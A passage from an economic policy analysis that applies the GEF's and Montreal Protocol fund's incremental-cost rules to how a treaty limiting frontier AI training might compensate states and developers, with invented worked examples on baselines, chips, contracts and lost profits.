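Dropping the calculation saved work that few people valued. Planners no longer had to hire a consultant to write a section that mostly repeated the rest of the document, and they could design a project as a whole without first separating its local benefits from its global ones. The change also fitted the council's wider effort to speed up the GEF, which included a target of less than 22 months from identifying a project to starting it.

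Dropping the calculation weakens the position of a country that thinks the GEF has offered too little. Under the old rules, the government planning the dam could have pointed to an incremental cost of $30.4 million and asked why the GEF was offering $20 million. Now it has a page of reasoning that fits either sum equally well. It can still complain that the grant is small, but it has no agreed figure to show that the grant is less than the conventions promise.

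Most countries probably lost less than this suggests. If a consultant wrote the calculation to match a grant that the GEF had already chosen, the figure would nearly always have supported the GEF's offer. The loss was greater for countries such as Brazil, whose officials could have produced their own figure. Donors also lost the calculation as a means of showing that a grant was too large.

The Green Climate Fund, a newer fund that also serves the climate convention, has a similar gap. Its charter provides for "agreed full and agreed incremental costs" but does not set out how to calculate them or which activities qualify for which. The fund's board asked its secretariat to work on a method, but had not agreed on one when it adopted a co-financing policy in 2019. The choice between full and incremental cost can matter more than any detail of the calculation. The raised coastal road in the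 earlier example costs $13 million in full, of which $3 million is the extra cost of building it higher.

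## Giving up frontier AI development: what would have happened otherwise

Researchers who propose limits on frontier AI usually offer states access to technology in return, and occasionally a share of profits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and describes three inducements: a joint international laboratory, AI resources for states that are not at the forefront, and trade privileges for states that meet common standards. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) tentatively suggests that shared development or access could bring states into a governance regime. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes access to advanced chips as the main inducement. States without certified rules for frontier AI could not import them,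 much as the Montreal Protocol bans trade with non-parties.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs, and only members could own or make AI chips in large numbers. Each government could buy chips from owners within its own country, or subsidise electricity for those who move their chips into monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they do not propose that one state reimburse another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) covers how to enforce a similar limit through licences, export controls and the chips themselves.

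*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a cash payment. It distinguishes between sharing resources such as chips and data, access to AI systems, and money, for instance through cash transfers, equity in AI companies or a global development fund. The money would come from AI companies' profits or from tax revenue, so the amount would depend on what the donors earn, not on what the recipient gives up. This resembles the surplus sharing that Swanson and Groom favour for biodiversity. It would work badly as payment for restraint, because a stricter limit on development would probably leave less profit to share. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) also concentrates on access.

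None of these proposals sets out an incremental cost formula. The following example applies the environmental funds' rules to a case their drafters never considered, and its three countries are invented.

### What the agreement forbids

Suppose the country that hosts the leading developers has the equivalent of five million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. One million of them train models larger than the treaty allows, 2.5 million run existing models for customers, and 1.5 million do other work, such as ranking search results. The country's companies plan to install another five million within a year and divide them in the same proportions.

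| Rule | Chips affected in the first year | What the country keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No training above a limit | 1 million in use, 1 million planned | Existing models and new data centres |
| No new data centres | 5 million planned | Everything it does today, including frontier training |
| No use of existing or new models | 3.5 million in use, 3.5 million planned | Other AI work |

The last row includes the training chips because nobody would train a model they could not run. A limit on training affects the fewest chips, and their owners can switch them to running existing models, as the owner of a swing plant could switch from making CFCs to making HCFC-22. The loss is then the difference between what a chip earns from training and what it earns from running existing models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, points out that much of the world's AI computing power is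 outside the top laboratories, although OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb far more of it in the next few years.

The examples below assume the first rule, with the limit Scher and colleagues chose. Under this rule, nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training, but everyone may go on using existing models. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, which would add to the cost, but the examples leave that out.

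By their figures, 100,000 H100 chips would reach the limit in under three hours. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 500 times as much computation. The limit would also have stopped developers well behind the leaders, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted amount. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, though some of these trigger oversight rather than a ban. If a ban started at 10²⁵ FLOP, DeepSeek could have trained R1 legally and would have no claim.

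The limit may also fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. To hold ability constant for two years, the treaty's governing body would have to cut the limit to about a ninth. Each cut would forbid training that had been legal the year before, and developers could ask for payment again, like the factory owners who had to stop using HFCs after they had already given up CFCs.

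### Present activity as the baseline

The easiest baseline to check is what a state was doing when it signed. Inspectors could count chips and read training records, and the leading country would claim compensation for one million chips every year. But such a count quickly goes out of date.

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In November its *Data Insights* reported that total capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. In January 2026 The Decoder had published *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At 2.6 times a year, that total would have become about 36 million by early December.

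If the leading country's forbidden training would have grown at the same rate, its original million chips would soon be only a small part of what it gives up.

| Years after signing | Chips it would have used, millions | Share that the present-activity baseline covers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 38 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 15 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 6 |

A refrigerator factory's output in the year before conversion is a fair guide to what it would have produced the year after. For frontier AI, a baseline based on output at signing would understate the loss within months, unless the AI boom ended, in which case the fund would overpay.

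The table assumes that training would have kept a constant share of all chips, but nobody knows whether it would have. One reason for doubt is that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6 times in the same year, according to Epoch AI's November estimate. Companies might therefore have moved chips from training to running agents even without a treaty. The treaty would not restrict running agents, so growth in that activity appears on both sides of the subtraction and adds nothing to the incremental cost.

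### Announced plans as the baseline

A fund could instead count what companies had said they would build. This would include some of the growth that a count at signing leaves out, but it would also pay companies for making announcements.

Suppose that each chip kept out of forbidden training costs its owner $5,000 a year, an invented figure that stands in for whatever losses the fund agrees to count. A company that intends to add 300,000 training chips announces 500,000. If the fund believes it, the fund pays an extra $1 billion a year for 200,000 chips that the company would never have bought. Even an honest company would have reason to announce its most ambitious plan before the talks began. A government could do the same with a national AI strategy.

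Many sincere plans would also have failed. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, as of June 2026, capital spending by five big American technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations later that year. After that, they need savings or outside money to keep building, and lenders may change their minds. Basing a payment on the full plan would mean treating all that finance as certain.

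The fund could accept only plans backed by financial commitments, such as signed chip orders, deposits and power contracts. The GEF's letters of commitment from co-funders work in a similar way. However, such evidence would cover only a short period, because companies that can build quickly need not sign contracts now for what they will do in three years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a data centre that draws a gigawatt, and about four months as the fastest completed construction of any frontier data centre.

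A contract for a data centre also doesn't prove that the owner would have used it for forbidden training, because the same data centre can run existing models, which the treaty allows. The assessor would need the developer's training plans as well, which are among a company's most closely guarded secrets.

### A projected path as the baseline

The remaining option is to forecast how much forbidden training a state would have done. This comes closest to what the formula requires but is the hardest of the three to agree on.

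Differences in the assumed growth rate compound quickly. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions to capacity grew by a factor of roughly 6 a year in 2023, but only 2.5 a year since 2024. Over three years, the earlier rate would multiply additions by 216 and the later one by about 16. A fund that had fixed its baseline on the 2023 rate would by now be paying for nearly 14 times as much new capacity as it would under the later rate. Revising the forecast every year would limit the error, but donors would no longer be certain of the total.

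The forecast also depends on assumptions about other countries' behaviour, such as their use of export controls. If the United States restricts the chips that another country can buy, it slows that country's development and lowers the loss the country could later claim. A donor could thus reduce its bill by tightening controls before signing. The recipient would want a forecast without the controls, while the donor could say that the controls would have continued without a treaty. The donor's position is closer to the formula, but it would encourage such tightening.

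The loss also depends on how long the limit lasts. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the limit rose after five years and developers then caught up quickly, the state would have lost only five years of frontier development. The fund would be paying for a change in timing, as the GEF does when it brings forward a dam that a country would have built later. Development might also continue under the limit, since Finke expects better data and algorithms to keep improving AI even when computing power is capped.

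Finally, the danger that motivates the treaty also affects the forecast. Scher and colleagues write that many people put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and they consider the risk higher than that. A fund that shares their view can hardly project decades of profit without accounting for the danger. The more dangerous it believes frontier development to be, the less it owes a state for stopping. A state that considers the danger exaggerated would demand more, even if it agreed with the fund on every figure about chips and revenue.

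### The same rules in three countries

Two more countries show how much the baselines differ. One has no frontier developer but has just announced a national programme to train large models on 50,000 chips. The other is some months behind the leaders, uses 100,000 chips for forbidden training and has announced an increase to 400,000. The leading country uses one million and plans to use two million. At $5,000 a chip, the claims for one year are as follows.

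| Billions of dollars | No frontier developer | Some months behind | Hosts the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present activity | 0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Announced plans | 0.25 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Projected, one year after signing | 0 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| Projected, three years after signing | 0 | 8.8 | 87.9 |

The sums depend on an invented price, which would also change as chips improve, but the proportions don't depend on that price. The follower gains more from announcements than the leader does here because the follower's plans are further above the trend.

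The country without a developer can claim nothing on two of the three baselines. Its best chance of a claim is a programme it has planned but not started, which a sceptical fund would reject. Yet the other parties want it to sign. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. Large companies could also quickly move their training to a country outside the treaty, with construction taking four months.

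The formula misses this because it measures what a country would have done, while the other parties care about what it could do, or let others do. Paying countries for what they could do would not work, because more than a hundred governments could say they had been about to found an AI laboratory. India had a better case for its future refrigerator factories, because demand for refrigerators was already rising.

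This country may still lose from the treaty, because its hospitals and businesses would have bought better foreign models that will not now be developed. But other countries' restraint causes that loss, whether or not this country signs. The country's own compliance costs are little more than those of keeping a register of chips and receiving inspectors. A flat sum, like the one the smallest consumers of HFCs receive, would suit these costs but give the government little reason to sign. That helps to explain why the published proposals rely on access to chips, which even a country without a developer can use. Access to existing models is a weaker offer because, as Dennis and colleagues note, ChatGPT, Claude and several others are already available in most countries.

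Some countries have no frontier developer but sell the equipment that frontier development uses. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential for producing them. Both companies' products would remain legal under the training limit, but the companies would probably sell fewer of them. The closest counterpart in the ozone case is a company that built filling machines for the old coolant, and the Indicative List has no item for that company's lost sales. Taiwan and the Netherlands could therefore lose a great deal without having an eligible claim, although a treaty that tracks chips would depend on their help more than on almost anyone else's.

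For the trailing country, the main dispute would be whether it would have caught up without the treaty. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that gap would have lasted, the follower's models would always have competed against better ones and earned less per chip, so the fund should pay it a lower rate. The follower could answer that it is giving up the chance to overtake. The leader could claim compensation for losing its advantage, a loss that Scher and colleagues list among the treaty's costs. The two claims cannot both succeed in full. If the follower can close the gap under the limit with better algorithms, the leader loses its advantage but the follower has given up less. If it cannot, the leader keeps its advantage because its existing models remain in use.

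### The largest losses are in the countries that usually pay

On the present-activity and projected baselines, the leading country accounts for 91 per cent of the three countries' losses. Actual losses may be similarly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025. This figure does not measure forbidden training, and some of the chips are outside the United States, but it suggests that most of the loss would fall on American owners.

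If the Montreal Protocol's funding rule were applied to AI, the United States would get nothing for its own restraint and would be asked to help pay for China's, because China is already entitled to money from the Multilateral Fund. Dennis and colleagues name the United States and China as the main countries with frontier developers in early 2025, and mention companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates that might join them. A French or Canadian developer would also get nothing, even if it were further behind than a Chinese developer that the fund paid.

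No environmental fund reimburses everyone without an income test. If a fund for forgone AI did, nine-tenths of the money in the example would go to the richest country, and any contribution from a poorer country would help compensate some of the world's most valuable companies. A poor country's parliament would be very unlikely to approve this.

The ozone negotiators needed to persuade developing countries, which had done little to cause the damage, so paying them did not reward those responsible. With AI, the states most responsible for the risk may also be the most reluctant to stop. Compensating them would mean paying the states that created the risk, while making the responsible states pay would leave them to bear their own losses. The leading state might still sign without compensation if it feared the risk enough, as rich countries accepted their own CFC cuts without being paid. It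 would weigh its losses when deciding whether to sign, but the fund would not count them.

At $500 million a year, even the smaller claim, which covers only the follower's present activity, would come to $1.5 billion over three years. That is more than twice the Multilateral Fund's whole budget for 2027 to 2029.

### A cut-off date when capacity doubles in months

A cut-off date would stop companies from adding to their claims after learning that a treaty was coming. The Multilateral Fund could accept a late date, and its usual HFC cut-off came more than three years after the Kigali Amendment. But AI capacity growing by a factor of 2.6 a year would increase more than twentyfold in that time.

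Scher and colleagues give states 120 days after the treaty enters into force to register every large cluster of chips. The register would be an obvious way to measure eligible capacity, but at the same growth rate capacity would rise by 37 per cent before the deadline. Some of that increase would be ordinary growth and some would be built to qualify, and inspectors could not tell which was which. Epoch AI found that the size of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, so one new site could change a country's claim considerably.

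The cut-off should therefore come before the register, ideally no later than the day governments announce that they will negotiate. Governments would have to reconstruct who owned what on that day, but sales records from a handful of chip makers would make this easier than it was for refrigerator factories. Companies with chips on order would complain, with some justification, that they had committed money in good faith. The fund could accept orders if a deposit was paid before the cut-off and refuse the rest.

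Counting chips is not enough, because the treaty restricts training and a company could assign chips to training just before the date. Averaging over several years would make this less rewarding, but it would also reduce honest claims. If training had grown by a factor of 2.6 each year, a three-year average would be about half of the latest year's level. One solution is to average over the last few months before the announcement, when nobody yet had a reason to inflate the figures.

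India's complaint about growth would also apply to a fixed cut-off date for AI, where forgone growth is most of the cost. A country that would have founded its first frontier laboratory a year after the cut-off would get nothing. However, a cut-off would let donors eventually stop paying. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a fund that paid only for chips in use before the date, and only for their normal life, would soon owe nothing.

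### Whether to pay the state or the company

The treaty would bind states, but companies would lose most of the income. If the fund pays the government and the government keeps the money, developers have a strong reason to move abroad or cheat. But the treaty needs the government's consent, and the government may gain little if the fund pays developers directly. Under the CFC closure agreements, the fund set a national total and each government divided it among its companies. This would suit AI reasonably well if the agreement required the government to pass on a stated share.

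Compensating both the developer and the state without coordinating the payments would count the lost tax twice. Suppose a developer would have earned $1 billion in profit and paid $200 million of it in tax. The developer has lost $800 million and the state $200 million. A fund that pays the developer the full $1 billion tax-free and also replaces the state's revenue pays $1.2 billion for a loss of $1 billion.

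It may be unclear which company to pay. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, a huge American data centre, and Anthropic as its user. Under the training limit, such an owner can rent out the chips for permitted work, while the developer loses the model it would have trained. Most of the compensation should then go to the developer, although the chips that inspectors can count belong to the owner.

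Foreign ownership would shrink many claims. If an American developer trained its models in a developing country, the Multilateral Fund's deduction for foreign ownership would remove the developer's loss from the host country's claim. The host could claim only its own losses, such as lost tax revenue and electricity sales, and the developer would have to seek compensation from the US government.

The fund would be unwise to pay all the money at once, whoever receives it, because a company can return its chips to forbidden training in an afternoon, whereas a dismantled CFC plant cannot restart. The draft treaty also lets a state withdraw with 12 months' notice. Annual payments after inspection, like those China received for giving up halons, would limit the loss to roughly one year's payment.

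## Which costs of forgone AI development the formula would count

Once a fund has agreed on a baseline, it still has to decide which losses to pay for. The examples here assume the same training limit as the earlier ones, so developers can keep selling their existing models. The table pairs each cost the Multilateral Fund covers or excludes with its nearest AI equivalent. "Countable" means existing rules support the claim with little argument, "disputed" means both sides could cite the rules, and "outside" means the claimant has nothing to cite.

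| Ozone precedent | AI counterpart | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs training and preventing illegal trade | Registering chips and admitting inspectors | Countable | Nobody would do this without the treaty |
| Dismantling plants | Moving chips into monitored buildings | Countable | Invoices show the cost |
| Retraining; compensation for displaced chemical workers | Moving researchers to permitted work | Countable | Payroll records show the cost |
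| Imported substitutes and extra royalties | Licences for permitted models | Disputed | A licence may cost less than the model it replaces |
| Plants that close early or stand idle | Idle training chips and data centres | Disputed | Most can do permitted work |
| No listed item | Cancelled contracts for chips, computing and power | Disputed | The developer's fee is its supplier's income |
| Lost profit of HFC producers | Profit from models never trained | Disputed | Nobody has sold these models yet |
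| No item for equipment makers | Chip makers' lost sales | Outside | Chip makers don't do the restricted training |
| No item for slower growth | Lost productivity across the economy | Outside | No company's accounts show it |

### Inspectors, staff and licences

Inspection is the simplest case because its baseline cost is zero, as with reports under the climate convention, so the whole cost is incremental. The ozone precedent is close, because countries can claim for writing policy, training customs officers and buying equipment to test refrigerants under UNEP's HFC guidelines. An AI host would need secure rooms, record-keeping and staff to accompany the inspectors.

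Audits could cost more than that. Scholefield and colleagues propose auditing a developer's models, information security and governance. They note that nobody yet knows how to build valid, reliable and comprehensive model tests, and that rewording a prompt can significantly change the result. Auditors may therefore have to repeat their tests, and a developer loses sales while it waits for approval to release a permitted model. The formula could count the auditors' fees, but counting the lost sales would raise all the problems of counting lost profit.

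Inspectors may also learn how a company trains its models. If a rival obtained that knowledge, the damage could exceed every other cost of inspection, and the company would struggle to prove where the rival got it. A fund would do better to pay for precautions against leaks than to promise compensation if one occurs.

Staff costs are likely to be small. If 1,000 researchers each spent three months learning new work, at a cost of $100,000 per person, the total would be $100 million, and many of them could find another job sooner. Researchers who own shares in their employer may lose far more if the share price falls, but a fund should count that loss only once, with the other shareholders' losses.

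The formula is harder to apply to licences. Suppose a government planned to spend $500 million a year on a national model and can instead license a permitted foreign one for $200 million a year. That is a saving of $300 million a year, so the country would receive nothing, even though it would depend on a foreign company for something it meant to own. The government could object that the foreign model is worse than the one it had planned. A fair comparison would use models of equal quality, but the planned model was never built, so nobody can assess its quality.

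### Reusing and reselling the chips

Training chips that switch to running existing models still earn money, and the fund should deduct what they earn at the price after the treaty. If the leading country's one million training chips joined the 2.5 million that already run existing models, the supply of chips for that work would grow by 40 per cent. Suppose this cut a chip's earnings from $10,000 a year to $8,000. The fund should then deduct $8,000 a year for each chip that moves. The owners of the other 2.5 million chips would lose $2,000 a year per chip, or $5 billion in total, but their customers would pay $5 billion less. If those customers are in the same country, it has no net loss to claim from the lower price.

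The price might not fall much, because demand for chips is strong. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026. The company told investors that this capacity cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. A developer in that position could stop training, move its own chips to serving customers and let the expensive contracts lapse. It would save more than the average price of computing suggests, and a strict assessor would deduct that saving.

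The money a developer no longer spends on training is another deduction, but outsiders have trouble measuring it. *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 as $8.945 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts computing and infrastructure for research alone at $9.7 billion over the same six months. Research expense can't exceed the total, so the two figures must use different definitions or one of them is wrong. Even a correct research figure would include work that the treaty allows, such as training small models, and an assessor would need the developer's internal records to separate out that work.

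An owner could also sell the chips. The fund should then deduct either the sale price or the future earnings from permitted work, but not both, because the buyer is paying for those earnings.

Chips lose value quickly even without a treaty, so the fund has to separate the treaty's effect from ordinary ageing. Suppose a developer paid $1 billion for a cluster of chips. Its accountants write off the cost evenly over five years, while the market price falls by 40 per cent a year.

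| Millions of dollars | New | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the accounts | 1,000 | 800 | 600 | 400 |
| Market price without a treaty | 1,000 | 600 | 360 | 216 |

The treaty takes effect after two years, and the market price drops from $360 million to $250 million because other developers are selling too. The treaty therefore causes a loss of $110 million. The owner could claim $350 million by starting from the value in its accounts, or $750 million by starting from the purchase price, but $640 million of the larger claim is the cost of owning the chips for two years. Buyers might also lower their offers as soon as talks began, so the fund would need a market price from before the talks were announced.

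Many developers rent their chips, so they have none to resell. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported debt deal of about $36 billion in which a separate company would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, a chip company, would protect the lenders who are repaid first by supporting the chips' residual value, which is what they are worth when the lease ends. If a treaty lowered resale prices, Broadcom could bear some of the loss even though it had not trained a model. It would have no more of a claim to compensation than the makers of chips and chip-making machines.

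### How long to pay

Payments for idle chips can end when the chips would have worn out or become obsolete, but inspection continues for as long as the treaty does. The Multilateral Fund's transition period is a poor model for inspection costs, because a state that hosts inspectors has nothing to switch to, and its costs are about the same in the tenth year as in the first. A better precedent is the fund's support for national ozone offices, which continues more than three decades after the fund began work.

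Licence fees could also continue indefinitely, but the country's claim would become harder to support every year. After five years, nobody could estimate with any confidence what it would have cost to keep the country's abandoned model up to date.

### Contracts that end and contracts that don't

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a filing for its stock market listing. Eight days later the company raised the total to $900.9 billion. About half of that falls before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The company has not yet spent this money. If a treaty lets it cancel a contract, the price it no longer pays is an avoided cost, which the fund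 should deduct, and only the cost of getting out of the contract is a cancellation cost.

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI show how different the two can be. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that they cover up to $120.5 billion of computing and will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic would then pay about $9.3 billion for the notice period at the full rate and avoid all later payments. It could still use the chips for permitted work during those 90 days, so it would lose less than $9.3 billion.

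Other contracts cannot be ended so easily. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Zinner explains that Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them, although it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. A training limit would presumably not count as a breach, because renting out chips would still be legal. Anthropic would owe the money with or without the treaty, so the payments cancel out in the subtraction. It would lose only if the capacity were worth less for permitted work than for training.

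A third group of commitments might never be carried out, even without a treaty. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) count $213.8 billion in *Anthropic, Amended* that depends on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that a party can terminate. An assessor who treated all of this as avoided cost would deduct too much from the claim, because some of the data centres involved might never have opened.

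When a developer avoids a cost, its supplier loses that income. If Anthropic left SpaceXAI's data centres, SpaceXAI would still have the buildings and would need another tenant. A power company that lost such a customer could usually sell the electricity to someone else, and would lose the difference in price and the cost of any lines built only for that site. A cancellation fee moves money from the developer to the supplier, so if both are in the same country, the fee costs the country nothing. The state's claim should therefore be smaller than the sum of its companies' claims. A fund that paid companies directly could easily reimburse the developer for the fee and then pay the supplier for rent that the fee had already replaced.

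Google, Amazon and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing, so each could claim the same loss twice, as a supplier and as a shareholder.

### Lost profit at companies that lose money

The owner of a closed CFC plant could show years of sales of the product that the treaty banned. An AI developer's past sales come from models it can still sell under the training limit, so its accounts are only indirect evidence of what it would have earned from the models it will never train. Even its past results are open to interpretation. These are Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026.

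| Billions of dollars | |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 |
| Adjusted operating profit | 2.5 |
| Operating loss | −0.6 |
| Net loss | −23.3 |

The adjusted figure leaves out share-based pay and the charges for matching employees' donations. A fund could reasonably ignore the donations, since they have little to do with earnings from the models. Adding back only the $2 billion in donation-matching charges turns the operating loss into a profit of about $1.4 billion. There is a stronger case for counting share-based pay, because it gives employees part of a company that would otherwise belong to the existing owners.

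Most of Anthropic's net loss comes from an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes become more valuable as the company does, and accountants record the increase as a loss. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of the $104 billion that the company lost in the first nine months of the year to such charges. Higher hopes for Anthropic's future therefore increased its reported losses, so net profit would be a useless basis for a claim.

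Operating profit avoids that problem but changes sign from one quarter to the next. Nolan reports a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Multiplying the second quarter by four gives a claim of $3.9 billion a year, while the third quarter alone gives no claim. Adding the two quarters and doubling the result gives about $0.8 billion a year.

OpenAI's accounts would support no claim, because it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Dina also notes that Anthropic counts all the sales it makes through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, the first method records $100 of revenue and $20 of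 cost, and the second records $80 of revenue. The profit is the same under both methods, so a fund could compare the two companies on profit but not on revenue.

These companies are unprofitable largely because they spend on future models, and a training limit would stop some of that spending. If OpenAI kept its customers and trained nothing above the limit, it might lose less money than it does now. An assessor who looked only at the first year's accounts could conclude that the treaty had helped the company, but would miss the large later profits that investors expect, which are why they have been covering its losses.

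It is also unclear whether the customers would stay. According to Kahn, much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can reduce their use or leave with little notice. Under a training limit, no rival could attract them with a much larger model, but developers selling similar models might compete harder on price. Price cuts and discounts had already reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

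A claim based on investors' expectations would be far larger. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at the close. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, reported $1.3 trillion using the same closing price of about $97 a share, so the two must have counted different numbers of shares. The higher figure probably includes shares the company had promised but not yet issued. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

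At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a company worth $1.75 trillion would have to make a profit of $175 billion every year for ever. Anthropic's entire revenue, at its third-quarter rate, is $68 billion a year. Investors are paying for growth that may not happen, and they change their minds quickly. The company was worth $2.01 trillion at the opening price that morning, about $260 billion more than at the close.

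A training limit would destroy only some of this value, since the company would keep its existing models. If a fund measured the loss by how far the share price fell when governments announced the treaty, the result would depend on how much investors expected the fund to pay. The price would fall furthest if they expected nothing, but if they expected full compensation, they would have no reason to sell and the fund would find almost no loss to compensate.

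### One developer, three claims

A hypothetical developer rents chips for forbidden training at $4 billion a year, under a contract it can't cancel that has three years left. The same chips would earn $3 billion a year in permitted work. The developer has also signed a $6 billion contract for more training chips over those three years, which it can cancel for $500 million. Over the same period, it would have spent $3 billion on data, experiments and other training costs. Its new models would have brought in $20 billion, after subtracting the cost of running them for customers.

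Retraining staff costs $200 million, and admitting inspectors costs $100 million a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example leaves out discounting.

| Billions of dollars, three years | Without the treaty | With the treaty | Incremental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from new models | 20.0 | 0 | +20.0 |
| Income from permitted work on the training chips | 0 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| Rent for those chips | −12.0 | −12.0 | 0 |
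| Contract for more chips | −6.0 | −0.5 | −5.5 |
| Other training costs | −3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Retraining staff | 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Inspectors | 0 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Result | −1.0 | −4.0 | +3.0 |

A narrow claim covers only the new costs that the treaty creates: the $500 million cancellation fee, $200 million for retraining and $300 million for inspection, or $1 billion in all. It would be unfair for a donor to subtract the $3 billion that the developer saves on data and experiments, which would leave nothing to pay. The developer would have spent that money to earn the $20 billion, and since the narrow claim excludes that income, it should also exclude the cost of earning it.

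The middle claim is $3 billion, the full subtraction over three years. The developer would have lost $1 billion without the treaty and loses $4 billion with it, so even a company with no profits can have a positive incremental cost. The "with the treaty" column already includes the $3 billion by which the developer's rent exceeds its income from permitted work, so paying that shortfall separately would double the claim.

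This middle figure is very sensitive to the forecast. The claim disappears if the new models would have earned $17 billion instead of $20 billion, and rises to $8 billion if they would have earned $25 billion. The three-year limit also affects the claim, because some of the models would still have been selling in the fourth year, after the developer had finished paying to train them. A longer period would probably make the claim larger but less reliable.

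Suppose investors valued the developer at $500 billion before the treaty and would value it at $300 billion afterwards if they expected no compensation. The broad claim would be the $200 billion difference. The fund should not add the $1 billion of new bills, because investors would already have allowed for them in the lower valuation.

| Claim | What it covers | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
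| Narrow | New bills that the treaty creates | 1 |
| Middle | All income and costs over three years | 3 |
| Broad | Investors' loss of expected future profits | 200 |

The broad claim for this one company is nearly 300 times the Multilateral Fund's budget for 2027 to 2029. It would also make taxpayers in other countries guarantee a forecast on which investors had chosen to risk their own money. The narrow claim errs the other way by ignoring forgone profits, so it would still be $1 billion even if the forbidden models had been certain to earn a fortune. The middle claim follows the formula most closely, but the two sides would probably bargain over the $20 billion until they reached a total both could accept, much as India and the donors did over CFCs.

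### Losses that no version of the claim includes

Even the broad claim covers only what the developer's owners lose.

- Businesses, hospitals and public services would have become more productive by using the models, and Finke assumes that governments negotiating a limit would expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial, sustained rise in economic growth.
- A state that stops also gives up the option of deciding later, with better information, whether to build frontier AI, and it may lose the specialists and suppliers it would need to start again.
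- It may become less secure if a rival cheats or leaves the treaty first.

One objection is that the formula would miss most of what a state gives up. In a $3 trillion economy, losing 0.1 per cent of output costs $3 billion a year, as much as the invented developer's middle claim for all three years. The effect of frontier AI could be many times larger. A government that accepted the formula might be paid for retraining and inspectors but not for far larger losses.

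Defenders of a modest fund can reply that the treaty itself is worth something to the state, because other countries stop too. Let C stand for the identifiable costs that the fund pays, U for the losses it leaves out, and B for the benefits that the state gets only by signing. The state gains from the deal if

payment + B > C + U

If the payment equals C, the condition becomes B > U. The fund doesn't have to estimate the value of lost productivity or security, because each government can judge whether the treaty's benefits outweigh those losses. The ozone fund worked this way. It never paid for slower growth, and developing countries joined anyway.

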